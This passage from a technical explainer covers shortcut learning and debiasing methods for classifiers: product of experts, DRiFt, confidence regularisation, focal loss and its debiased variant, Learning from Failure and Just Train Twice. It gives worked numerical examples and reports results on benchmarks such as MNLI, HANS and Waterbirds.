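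A different explanation is that networks favour common cues. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses linear networks trained on clustered data, where the examples sharing a common shortcut form the large clusters. It shows that the network learns the features of large clusters faster and gives them more weight in the final output. In a simplified case, a feature whose cluster holds a share π of the data gets a weight of π / (s + π), where s is the average variance within clusters. With s = 1, clusters holding 90% and 10% of the data get weights of 0.47 and 0.09. With s = 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91, so the imbalance matters much less when examples within a cluster are nearly identical.

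Lim and colleagues found the same tendencies in experiments with nonlinear networks, including the image classifier ResNet-18. On real images, the shortcuts were less predictive than the proper cues but easier for the networks to learn. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in texture images. Networks relied on a few low-frequency components, although the many high-frequency ones predicted the label better.

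Training settings may also matter. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) derive that training on the whole dataset at each step favours shortcuts, while training on small batches favours the proper cue. Their proof assumes the network already contains separate subnetworks for the two. In their experiments on coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, and adding random noise to the images increased it.

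### Where the in-distribution loss comes from

When a debiased model loses accuracy on ordinary data, there are usually several causes, only some of them unavoidable. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) shows this unusually clearly because it tests several bias-only models with several main models. Its method, DRiFt, is closely related to product of experts. It trains a bias-only model, adds that model's scores to the main model's scores while the main model trains, and then discards the bias-only model. The paper also tests deleting the training examples that the bias-only model got right.

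The table gives accuracy on MNLI. The bias-only model received the hypothesis alone, a set of hand-made features (such as word overlap, negation and length), or the words of both sentences without their order. DA is a small network that compares words and ignores their order.

| Main model | Ordinary training | DRiFt, hypothesis only | DRiFt, hand-made features | DRiFt, unordered words | Deletion, hand-made features |
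|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.5 | 84.3 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 51.7 |
| ESIM | 78.1 | 75.0 | 68.9 | 68.8 | 37.4 |
| DA | 72.2 | 68.6 | 58.8 | 56.3 | 34.6 |

In return, DRiFt with hand-made features greatly improved BERT on HANS. On the examples that reorder the premise's words, F1 rose from 7.8 to 70.9 for the "not entailed" class and from 67.2 to 77.4 for entailment.

According to He, Zha and Wang, DRiFt loses accuracy on MNLI because it does not optimise performance on the training distribution and because its corrections on biased examples reduce the effective amount of training data.

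Part of the accuracy loss comes from giving up the shortcut's own information, as in the 80% case. But a bias-only model can also capture legitimate content, which training then discourages the main model from learning. A model given only the unordered words reaches 66.1% on MNLI, and the researchers note that these words carry a good deal of a sentence's meaning. When trained against this bias-only model, DA lost 15.9 points and BERT lost only 2.4, probably because BERT can learn much more from a sentence than its word list.

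Balancing the data can discard content in the same way. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) gives the example of a label that is positive when exactly one of two words is present. Neither word alone predicts the label, so the data are already balanced for single words. Balancing them for pairs of words as well would leave nothing to learn.

Reweighting reduces the effective number of training examples. With the weights of 0.56 and 5 that balance the two-cue example, the 1,000 weighted examples carry about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size (the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares).

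He, Zha and Wang isolated this effect by adding a label word to the start of each SNLI hypothesis. The word was set to the true label in a chosen share of training examples and to a random label in the rest. When the share was 90%, ordinary training lost about 20 points on test data with random label words, while DRiFt with a hypothesis-only model lost at most about 5 points at any share. Deleting exactly the examples whose word was set to the true label did better than ordinary training at every share, but accuracy still fell as the share grew because fewer examples remained. If the word is always right, the bias-only model solves every example and DRiFt has nothing to learn from, so only new or altered data can help.

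Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, examined which MNLI examples a BERT model trained with product of experts got wrong. Most of the drop in accuracy came from examples that the bias-only model could solve, which had given the main model little training signal. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored MNLI accuracy but returned HANS accuracy to its original low level.

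Confidence regularisation keeps every example but makes the training targets less certain where the bias is strong. It first trains a teacher model in the ordinary way. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of β, the method raises each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β and rescales them to sum to one. In a two-class task with β = 0.9, a teacher probability of 97% for the correct label becomes a target of about 59%, which still favours that label. A new model then trains on these targets.

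The method kept BERT's accuracy at 84.3% on MNLI and raised its HANS score from 61.1% to 69.1%. Product of experts reached about the same HANS score (69.2%) but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. Much of that loss was therefore avoidable. Neither model is close to solving HANS, however, so these results do not show that the overlap cue could be removed completely without losing accuracy.

Confidence regularisation did less well on Quora question pairs, where the task is to recognise duplicates. Word overlap alone solved almost 80% of the training examples, and the bias-only model was more than 80% confident in the correct answer on 53% of them, compared with 12% on MNLI. Accuracy on duplicates fell from 88.4% to 85.0% with confidence regularisation and to 80.8% with product of experts.

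A debiasing method can also over-correct, subtracting more than the shortcut contributed. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, prove when this happens for methods such as product of experts. With two balanced labels, the ideal debiased model's choice differs from that of the best in-distribution rule exactly when the bias-only model gives the rule's chosen label a higher probability than all the evidence together supports.

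In the two-cue example with an 80% content cue, the shortcut's label has a true probability of 69.2% when the cues disagree. An accurate bias-only model gives that label 90%, so the debiased model switches to the content cue's label, as it should. When the cues agree, their shared label has a true probability of 97.3%, and the debiased model still chooses it. But if the bias-only model is overconfident and gives the shortcut's label 98%, the debiased model always chooses the opposite label, even when both cues support the shortcut's label, and its in-distribution accuracy is 10%.

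Real cases are milder. Product of experts lowered the MNLI accuracy of Xiong and colleagues' BERT from 84.2% to 82.8% and raised its HANS accuracy from 61.2% to 68.1%. Calibrating the bias-only model, which means adjusting its probabilities to match how often it was right, brought MNLI accuracy back to 84.1% and raised HANS accuracy to 70.7%. The HANS gain from calibration is within the variation between runs, but the MNLI recovery is not. With a hypothesis-only bias model, which had been underconfident, calibration lowered MNLI accuracy from 83.2% to 82.7%, as the theorem predicts. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (2021) describes a related problem, "bias over-estimation", and also reduces it by weakening the correction.

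Deleting examples over-corrects most severely. When He, Zha and Wang used unordered words to choose which examples to delete, ESIM scored 22.2% on SNLI, well below the 34.2% from always guessing the most common label. The deletion left only examples on which the word cue was wrong, so the network learned the cue in reverse; a shortage of data cannot push a model below chance. When they used hand-made features instead, BERT's F1 on the same HANS examples as before was 66.0 for "not entailed" and 10.0 for entailment, close to the 66.7 and 0 of a model that always answers "not entailed".

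Testing on inputs without the shortcut can separate unavoidable loss from the other kinds. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman in positive ones and Adam Sandler in negative ones. With a strong IRM penalty, the accuracy gap between reviews with matching and misleading names shrank from 29.6 points to 5.5. But accuracy on the original reviews, without inserted names, fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. Losing the inserted cue cannot explain that fall, so the penalty must have suppressed other useful information.

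### The case for keeping the shortcut

If the loss is unavoidable, removing the shortcut may be the wrong choice. Suppose a share m of the inputs in use resembles the training data, where the shortcut is right 90% of the time, and the shortcut is uninformative on the rest, where it is right 50% of the time. A model that follows the shortcut then scores 90m + 50(1 − m) per cent, which is higher than the content cue's 80% when m is above three quarters. This compares only average accuracy, and someone who cares about the worst-served group may still prefer the content cue.

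Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* that a model should use shortcuts but relearn how they relate to the label in each new setting. Their method trains a classifier on cues whose link to the label stays the same across several training sources. In a new setting, it uses this classifier's predictions as provisional labels for unlabelled data and measures how the shortcut relates to them. It then corrects for the provisional labels' known error rates and adds the log-odds from the stable cues to those from the shortcut.

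For two labels, the corrected probability of label 1 at a given shortcut value is

(q + a_0 + a_1 − 1 − a_1) / (a_0 + a_1 − 1) = (q + a_0 − 1) / (a_0 + a_1 − 1)

where q is the share of provisional labels equal to 1 at that value, and a_0 and a_1 are the accuracies of the provisional labels on the two classes. Suppose that the shortcut of the two-cue example is right only 10% of the time in a new setting, and that the content cue supplies the provisional labels. Among inputs where the shortcut points to label 1, the share of provisional 1s is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. The formula gives (0.26 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6 = 10%, the true figure. The combined classifier then uses the shortcut in reverse and scores 90%, ten points more than the content cue alone.

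Eastwood and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with a content cue that predicted the label 75% of the time and a shortcut whose correlation with the label reversed at test time. Ordinary training scored 9.9%, a classifier restricted to the content cue about 75%, and their method 89.2%; the best possible score was 90%. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adaptation added only two to three points. On a medical image dataset, all the methods performed about equally well.

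The method needs a batch of unlabelled data from each new setting, and the shortcut must relate to the label in the same way throughout the batch. The proof also requires the cues to be independent given the label, although the method still scored 88.6% on a synthetic dataset that broke this condition. The method does not help with a single unusual input, such as the sentence about Bibi and Islam, if the rest of the batch consists of ordinary sentences in which the names still predict the relation well.

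## Focal loss: weighting examples by the model's own difficulty

Focal loss is one of the simplest ways to change how much each training example counts, because it uses only the model's own predictions. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* for networks that detect objects by classifying about 100,000 locations in an image. Almost all of these locations show only background, and they can outnumber those containing an object by 1,000 to 1. The network soon classifies most background correctly, but each background location still adds a little cross-entropy loss, and together these small losses can outweigh those from the locations that contain an object.

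Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by a weight that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct label:

FL(p) = −(1 − p)^γ log p

Here p is the model's probability for the correct label and γ (gamma) is a constant that the trainer sets. At γ = 0 the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and larger values cut the loss on easy examples more sharply. Lin and colleagues got their best results with γ = 2, which gives these values:

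| p | Cross-entropy | Weight (1 − p)² | Focal loss | Gradient relative to cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.029 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.16 | 0.082 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.64 | 1.030 | 1.16 |

The last column differs from the weight because changing p changes both the weight and the cross-entropy. It equals (1 − p)^γ − γ(1 − p)^(γ−1) p log p. Since training follows the gradient, the hardest example in the table gains a factor of about 40 relative to the easiest, although the ratio of their weights is 64.

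### Why it might reduce a bias, and why it may not

The hope that focal loss will reduce bias rests on the order in which networks learn. Nam and colleagues tracked the training loss separately for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples. Where the bias was harder to learn than the task, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. Where it was easier, the loss on aligned examples quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on conflicting examples rose before it began to fall. In that case, focal loss should shift weight towards conflicting examples early in training, without anyone having to identify them.

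In the two-cue example, suppose a network has learned only the shortcut and gives the shortcut's label a probability of 90%. At γ = 2, the 900 aligned examples have a total weight of 9 and the 100 conflicting examples have a total weight of 81, which is 90% of the combined weight. But the network can reduce the focal loss by becoming less confident, without learning the content cue. For a model that knows only the shortcut, the best confidence under focal loss is about 69%. At that confidence, the conflicting examples hold only 36% of the weight, far less than the initial 90% but still more than their 10% share of the data.

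*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for any γ, the prediction that minimises the expected focal loss on an input ranks the labels in the same order as their true probabilities. Its top label is therefore the one that cross-entropy would also choose. However, the predicted probabilities are generally wrong when γ is above zero. If the highest one exceeds 0.5, it is too low unless the true probability is 100%.

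In the two-cue example, minimising focal loss with γ = 2 lowers the probability of the shortcut's label from 97.3% to about 79% when the cues agree, and from 69.2% to about 58% when they disagree. Both remain above 50%, so the classifier still always follows the shortcut. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, focal loss therefore does nothing about this bias. It can help only by changing how the network learns during training, for instance by leading it to a better content cue that ordinary training would have missed.

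Distorting the probabilities can even be useful, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. In *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), focal loss reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on MNLI from 8.1 to 4.4 points.

The same study compared focal loss with ordinary training on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each method, it tried 16 random settings on each dataset and reran the best with three random seeds. With no group labels for training or tuning, focal loss averaged 57.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 59.9% for ordinary training. Focal loss scored higher on three datasets and lower on nine.

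Some of these datasets have problems other than shortcuts, such as rare classes. On the four that Yang and colleagues list as containing spurious correlations, focal loss did better by an average of 0.15 points. All of that came from a 2.5-point gain on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Results from ordinary training varied by more than that between seeds.

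### Taking difficulty from a biased model

Plain focal loss measures difficulty with the model it is trying to improve, so the weights change whenever that model does. Learning from Failure, the method of Nam and colleagues, adds a second network whose only job is to rely on the shortcut. Both networks train side by side. The biased one uses generalised cross-entropy, which emphasises examples that it already gets right. The other uses cross-entropy with the weight

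W = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_D)

where CE_B and CE_D are the losses of the biased and the debiased network on that example. Suppose that the debiased network is undecided and gives the correct label 50%. If the biased network gives that label 90%, the weight is 0.13, and if it gives it 10%, the weight is 0.77.

The second network has to be biased on purpose. On coloured digits with 99% aligned training images, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 50.3% to 74.0%. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy was 49.9%. An ordinary network learns some of the digits as well as the colours, so its errors don't reliably identify the images that conflict with the bias. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, the full method raised accuracy on a balanced test from 70.3% to 84.2%.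 Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group and needs group labels for training, reached 85.4%.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, found that an ordinary network can serve as the biased network if training stops early enough. Their method trains a network for a limited number of passes through the data and lists the training examples it gets wrong. It then repeats each listed example λ times in the training set and trains a new network in the ordinary way. The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

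| Dataset | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 91.2 / 78.0 | 93.3 / 86.7 |
| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 85.1 / 77.2 | 88.0 / 81.1 |
| MNLI | 82.4 / 67.9 | 80.8 / 70.2 | 78.6 / 72.6 |
| CivilComments | 92.6 / 57.4 | 92.5 / 58.8 | 91.1 / 69.3 |

The list of errors is a crude guide to the worst group. In Waterbirds, water birds on land make up 1.2% of the training images and 19.1% of the errors. In MNLI, the dataset where Just Train Twice gained least, the share of the worst group (neutral pairs with a negation word) rises only from 1.0% to 2.2%. The list's effect depends on which groups its examples come from, not on the particular examples. When Liu and colleagues replaced each listed image with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds barely changed (86.0%).

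Part of the gain probably comes from balancing the classes rather than from weakening the shortcut. Only 23% of the Waterbirds training images show water birds, so the errors include many water birds on water, where the background matches the label. Leaving these images out of the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. In Yang and colleagues' comparison without group labels, sampling the classes equally averaged 64.3% worst-group accuracy, against 60.1% for Just Train Twice and 52.9% for Learning from Failure.

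*Signal is Harder to Learn than Bias* (Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues, 2023) uses the focal weight but takes the probability from a biased classifier. Two encoders turn each image into a "signal" and a "bias" representation, and a decoder reconstructs the image from both. The biased classifier trains on the bias representation with generalised cross-entropy. The main classifier trains on the signal representation, with each example weighted by (1 − p_B)^q, where p_B is the biased classifier's probability for the correct label and q lies between 0 and 1. The main classifier therefore cannot change this weight by becoming less confident. Debiased focal loss has the same form but takes p from a bias-only model.

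If the biased classifier in the two-cue example gives the shortcut's label a probability of 90%, then with q = 1 the aligned examples have a total weight of 900 × 0.1 = 90 and the conflicting examples 100 × 0.9 = 90. The shortcut then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data. This balance holds only for two labels. With ten labels, if the other nine are equally common among the conflicting examples, the shortcut's label would still have about eight times the weight of each other label, down from 81 times without weighting.

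The researchers varied the share of bias-conflicting images among coloured digits and measured accuracy on an unbiased test set:

| Conflicting share | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Signal is Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.9 | 70.2 | 85.2 |
| 10% | 91.2 | 82.0 | 85.4 |
| 5% | 85.5 | 81.2 | 86.1 |
| 2% | 73.3 | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| 1% | 59.4 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| 0.5% | 43.7 | 60.4 | 71.6 |

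Ordinary training is best when at least 10% of the images conflict with the bias, probably because that is enough for the network to learn the digits, and the weighted methods then lose much of the remaining data without benefit. The debiasing methods are clearly better only at 2% and below. The focal weight accounts for part of the improvement over Learning from Failure. When Vandenhirtz and colleagues put the older weight into their architecture, accuracy at 1% conflicting images fell from 80.0% to 74.2%. On a second dataset, where each class of object is paired with a type of image corruption such as blur, Learning from Failure did better than their method at 2% and below.

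These scores are comparable only within a study. With 0.5% conflicting images, ordinary training on coloured digits scored 35.3% in Nam and colleagues' experiments, 43.7% here and 80.2% in Do and colleagues' experiments, so the datasets cannot be equally hard.

### How the weights go wrong

**Focal loss gives mislabelled examples more weight.** Lin and colleagues point out that it does the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of outliers. An example with a wrong label is hard for any model that has learned the task. Networks also tend to learn such examples late, and Nam and colleagues compare them to bias-conflicting examples in this respect. A method that uses only difficulty cannot distinguish mislabelled examples from bias-conflicting ones.

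The damage from label noise depends on how rare the conflicting examples are. Suppose random errors flip 2% of the labels in the two-cue example. Of the 900 aligned examples, 18 now appear to conflict with the shortcut, alongside 98 that really do, so about 16% of the examples that gain weight have wrong labels. If only 1% of examples conflicted with the shortcut, that share would be about two thirds. Label noise is thus most dangerous where the table above shows the largest gains from weighting. The quickest check is to read a sample of the training examples with the highest weights. Capping the weights limits the effect of any one wrong label, but it also limits the weight given to the rarest genuine examples.

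Reweighting has little effect once a network fits its training data. A large network can memorise the bias-conflicting examples while still using the shortcut on everything else. Their loss is then almost zero, so even multiplying it by fifty changes little. With focal loss, the weights also approach zero. The symptom is near-perfect training accuracy on bias-conflicting examples with no improvement on the challenge set.

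Liu and colleagues note that reweighting methods need early stopping or strong regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) for this reason. When they chose settings by average instead of worst-group validation accuracy, training was generally longer and regularisation weaker. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy then fell from 86.7% to 62.5% for Just Train Twice and from 78.0% to 44.1% for Learning from Failure. The first stage of Just Train Twice is also sensitive to training length. It worked well on Waterbirds with 40 to 60 passes through the data, but a network trained for too long makes few errors, which leaves little to reweight.

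Updating the weights frequently also lowers worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues tried recomputing the list of errors from the final model as it trained. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% when they updated the list every 50 epochs and 77.1% when they updated it every 10. Plain focal loss recomputes its weights at every step, which may be another reason it gains so little.

One way around memorisation is to train the network normally and then rebalance the data only for its final layer, which has far fewer parameters. Yang and colleagues found that, on the datasets where shortcuts were the main problem, balancing the data for the final layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing it for the layers below lowered that accuracy by 0.3 points. On these datasets, the network had apparently already learned the proper cues in ordinary training, but its final layer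 was not using them enough.

**Accuracy on the majority groups falls.** Just Train Twice lost 7.6 points of average accuracy on CelebA and 3.8 on MNLI. Learning from Failure can lose far more. When Yang and colleagues tuned it with group labels, its average accuracy on CivilComments was 65.5%, against 85.4% for ordinary training. Giving up a shortcut cannot explain this loss, because worst-group accuracy was also lower, at 51.0% against 63.7%.

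Too large a weight reverses the correlation between the shortcut and the label. Suppose the first network in Just Train Twice gets exactly the 100 conflicting examples wrong. Repeating each of them nine times (λ = 9) balances the shortcut. The best rule for the new training set follows the content cue if λ is between 2.25 and 36, the shortcut if λ is lower, and the opposite of the shortcut if λ is higher. The range is wide here because the list of errors is perfect and the content cue is fairly strong. If the content cue were right 60% of the time, the range would be only 6 to 13.5.

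Do and colleagues found that a network with fixed weights learned slowly, because most of its updates came from bias-aligned examples with very small weights. To avoid this, they start with equal weights and gradually move to the final ones.

### Computing the weights instead of setting them

If we know how strongly the shortcut predicts each label, we don't need to guess λ. Do and colleagues derive the weight 1/p(label | bias) and estimate the probability with a deliberately biased classifier. In the two-cue example, each aligned example gets a weight of 1.11 and each conflicting example gets 10, so each set has a total weight of 1,000. Unlike 1 − p, this weight balances the shortcut for any number of labels, if the biased classifier's probabilities are accurate.

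Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, show that Just Train Twice is a rough version of a similar rule, which weights each example by the inverse frequency of its shortcut value within its class. They estimate these frequencies from the shares of each class that a first model gets right and wrong. In the two-cue example, the shares are 90% and 10%, which corresponds to λ = 9.

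Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning*, argue that hand-set weights easily overemphasise the minority groups and harm the majority, and that a simple split into aligned and conflicting examples misses cases with several shortcuts. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a network on a random 10% of the data, which makes it rely heavily on the shortcut.
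2. For each class, select the half of the examples on which this network is most confident. Few of these conflict with the bias, so a second network trained on them is more biased still.
3. Use the second network's predictions as bias labels, count how often each occurs with each class, and compute the weights from the counts.

The weight for bias label i and class j is q_i / P_ij, where q_i is the share of bias label i in the whole dataset and P_ij is its share within class j. With accurate bias labels, the two-cue example gets weights of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and 0.5/0.1 = 5, the same as when the trainer knows which examples conflict. Zhao and Zhang report that the method matches methods with true bias labels on two-class tasks and beats them on strongly biased tasks with many classes. It removes the search for λ, but someone still has to choose the 10% and the half. Label noise remains a problem,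 because a mislabelled example falls in the same cell of the table as a genuine bias-conflicting one and gets the same large weight.

A single difficulty score can also hide how hard an example's content is. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyse this in a simplified model of a two-class network. If the shortcut's strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the content's strength, where α is the share of aligned examples, then early in training the expected loss is below log 2 (the loss of a coin flip) for every aligned example and above it for every conflicting one, however hard the content is. With 90% aligned examples, the shortcut only has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the content. A photograph of an unusual water bird on water therefore counts as easy, although the network could learn a lot from it.

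Their remedy is to score the two kinds of difficulty separately. A first network trains with extra weight on the examples it finds easiest, so it learns mainly the shortcut. A second network then trains with the first one's log-probabilities added to its own outputs, as in DRiFt. Each example gets one score from its losses in each stage, and the method uses both scores to select a subset that includes informative examples with and without the shortcut. Ordinary training on 10% of the Waterbirds data, selected this way, improved worst-group accuracy by 11.3 points over ordinary training. Selecting examples avoids large weights, but the scores depend on how well the first network isolates the shortcut.

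## Weighting by a bias-only model: debiased focal loss and product of experts

Focal loss and related methods estimate an example's difficulty from how a network learns. When we know which part of the input carries the shortcut, we can instead train a bias-only model on that part and use its predictions in the main model's loss. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) describes two such losses.

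Let p_B(k) and p_M(k) be the probabilities that the bias-only model and the main model give to label k, and let y be the correct label. *Debiased focal loss* (DFL) is

DFL = −(1 − p_B(y))^γ log p_M(y)

This is focal loss, except that the weight depends on the bias-only model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use γ = 2 by default. (They print the formula without its minus sign, which an implementation needs.)

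*Product of experts* (PoE) multiplies the two models' probabilities, rescales the products to sum to one, and applies cross-entropy to the result:

p_C(k) = p_B(k) p_M(k) / Σ_j p_B(j) p_M(j)

PoE loss = −log p_C(y)

Both losses use the same training loop. In natural language inference, with the hypothesis as the biased part and an encoder that both models share, each step runs as follows:

1. The encoder processes the premise and hypothesis together, and the main classifier computes p_M.
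2. The encoder processes the hypothesis alone, and a small second classifier, the bias-only branch, computes p_B.
3. Cross-entropy on p_B updates the bias-only branch but not the encoder. Otherwise the encoder would learn to represent the cues that the method is meant to suppress.
4. The DFL or PoE loss updates the encoder and the main classifier but not the bias-only branch.

After training, the trainer deletes the bias-only branch and predicts with p_M alone. To handle several biases at once, both methods use one bias-only model per bias. PoE multiplies p_M by the output of each one, while DFL averages their outputs.

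Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (*Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, 2019) and He, Zha and Wang proposed product of experts at about the same time, but trained the bias-only model first and then froze it. He, Zha and Wang's version, DRiFt, adds logits where PoE adds log-probabilities, and the two give the same loss because adding a constant to all logits does not change the softmax. Training both models at once saves a training stage, but the bias-only model's first predictions are close to uniform, so the main model's first updates are close to those of ordinary training.

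### Why product of experts ignores what the shortcut explains

Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient for the main model's logit of label k is p_M(k) − 1 if k is the correct label and p_M(k) otherwise. PoE replaces p_M with p_C in this formula, so the size of an update depends on how wrong the combined prediction is. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability close to 1, the combined prediction is right for nearly any main-model prediction, the gradient is close to zero, and the main model learns almost nothing from the example. If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, PoE is identical to ordinary training.

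In the two-cue example, suppose the main model starts undecided and the bias-only model assigns 90% probability to the shortcut's label. Under product of experts, the gradient on the correct label's logit has size 0.1 for a bias-aligned example and 0.9 for a bias-conflicting one. The 900 aligned examples push the model towards the shortcut with a total of 90, and the 100 conflicting examples push it away with the same total, so the two cancel. Under ordinary training the totals would be 450 and 50. Under DFL with γ = 2 they are 4.5 and 40.5, which pushes the model against the shortcut from the start.

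Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning from others' mistakes* that when the bias-only model is confidently wrong, the main model keeps receiving large updates even after it classifies the example correctly. Suppose the bias-only model's log-odds are 5 against the correct label and the main model's are 5 in favour. The combined model then gives the correct label a probability of 50%, and the gradient has size 0.5, compared with 0.007 under ordinary cross-entropy. The large updates are useful if the example really conflicts with the bias, but harmful if its label is wrong.

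### What each loss leads to with unlimited data

We assume that the bias-only model is calibrated, the cues are independent given the label, and the main model is flexible enough to minimise its loss on every input. The content cue favours its label by 4 to 1, and the shortcut favours its label by 9 to 1. The true odds for the shortcut's label are therefore 4 × 9 = 36 when the cues agree and 9 / 4 = 2.25 when they disagree.

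The PoE loss is lowest when p_C equals the true probability. The odds of p_C are the odds of p_B times the odds of p_M, so the main model's odds must be 36 / 9 = 4 when the cues agree and 2.25 / 9 = 1/4 when they disagree. These are the odds given by the content cue alone, so PoE cancels the shortcut exactly. The same argument holds for any number of labels.

DFL gives aligned examples a weight of 0.1^γ and conflicting ones a weight of 0.9^γ, which changes the odds in favour of the shortcut's label from 9 to 9 × (0.1 / 0.9)^γ = 9^(1−γ). At γ = 1 the odds are 1 and the shortcut carries no information. At γ = 2 they are 1/9, so the model learns to treat the shortcut as evidence for the opposite label. The table shows the main model's probability for the shortcut's label and the resulting accuracy.

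| | Ordinary training | PoE | DFL, γ = 1 | DFL, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | 97.3% | 80% | 80% | 30.8% |
| Cues disagree | 69.2% | 20% | 20% | 2.7% |
| In-distribution accuracy | 90% | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Accuracy on a balanced challenge set | 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

At γ = 2, the model always predicts the opposite of the label the shortcut indicates, so it would score 100% on a reversed challenge set. The model follows the content cue only if γ is between 0.37 and 1.63. A stronger content cue widens this range. If the content cue were right 95% of the time, its odds of 19 would exceed those of the reversed shortcut, and γ = 2 would not reduce accuracy.

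Over-correction is also smaller when the bias is weaker or there is a third label. A hypothesis-only model classifies about two thirds of SNLI correctly. If it gives its preferred label a probability of 67% and the other two 16.5% each, the odds of the preferred label over either of the others are 4.1. DFL with γ = 2 lowers these odds to about 0.6, which is close to neutral. This may be why γ = 2 has worked on inference data. For a bias-only model that is 90% sure, the odds would fall from 18 to 0.2.

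DFL also reduces the bias-only model's prediction to one number per example, the probability of the correct label, while PoE uses the whole distribution. Clark and colleagues showed why this matters by adding a token to MNLI hypotheses that matched the label only 3% of the time, so it usually ruled out one of the three labels. The bias-only model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, which made the weights nearly equal. With randomised tokens at test time, weighting by 1 − p_B(y), which is DFL with γ = 1, scored 70.4%, against 68.1% for ordinary training and 77.3% for PoE. A model trained on random tokens scored 78.9%.

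*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) uses the name "product of experts" for a different loss. It weights each example by the inverse of the bias-only model's highest probability, raised to the power 1.5, whether or not the label with that probability is correct. In the two-cue example, all 1,000 examples would get the same weight, so the weighting would not reduce the shortcut. On SNLI, the main model's agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%, and accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%.

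### Where practice departs from the assumptions

The closest real test of the derivation is another experiment by Clark and colleagues, in which the added token matched the MNLI label 80% of the time in training. The gap between accuracy with informative tokens and accuracy with random ones measures how much a model uses the token:

| Training | Informative tokens | Random tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
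| Ordinary | 86.5 | 69.4 | 17.1 |
| DFL, γ = 1 | 82.7 | 75.4 | 7.3 |
| PoE | 81.3 | 76.3 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary, on random tokens | 78.9 | 78.9 | 0 |

PoE therefore removed only about 70% of the model's dependence on the shortcut token, even though the bias-only model received exactly the right feature.

**The cues may not be independent.** In a third experiment, a second token at the end of the hypothesis showed whether the first was informative or random. The bias-only model did not receive this second token. On examples where the first token was random, the PoE model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label that token indicated, whereas an unbiased model would assign 33%. The main model could use the second token to detect when the bias-only model would be wrong, and it had learned to subtract that model's prediction. When the bias-only model is removed, this subtraction introduces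 an error.

Clark and colleagues' remedy, the *learned-mixin*, raises the bias-only probabilities to a power g(x) that the main model computes for each input, so the main model can ignore them where they are unreliable. On the data with the second token, this raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.8%, compared with 78.9% for training on random tokens. But the main model can also set g to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut. An added penalty prevents this by pushing the bias-only component towards confident predictions.

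VQA-CP is a set of questions about images in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test data. On it, PoE scored 39.9%, barely better than ordinary training at 39.2%. The learned-mixin scored 48.7% without the penalty and 52.1% with it. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty on the test set, so the 52.1% is optimistic.

The bias-only model's prediction reflects the overall frequency of each label as well as the shortcut, and PoE removes both from the main model. This matters when the labels are unbalanced. Suppose 80% of pairs have no relation, and the evidence in a sentence favours a relation by 2 to 1. The correct answer is "no relation", at odds of 2 to 1, but the PoE main model would predict a relation. Clark and colleagues don't correct for label frequency because their classes were balanced or because they wanted to remove the class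 preference anyway. When neither reason applies, dividing p_B(k) by the frequency of label k during training keeps the preference in the main model.

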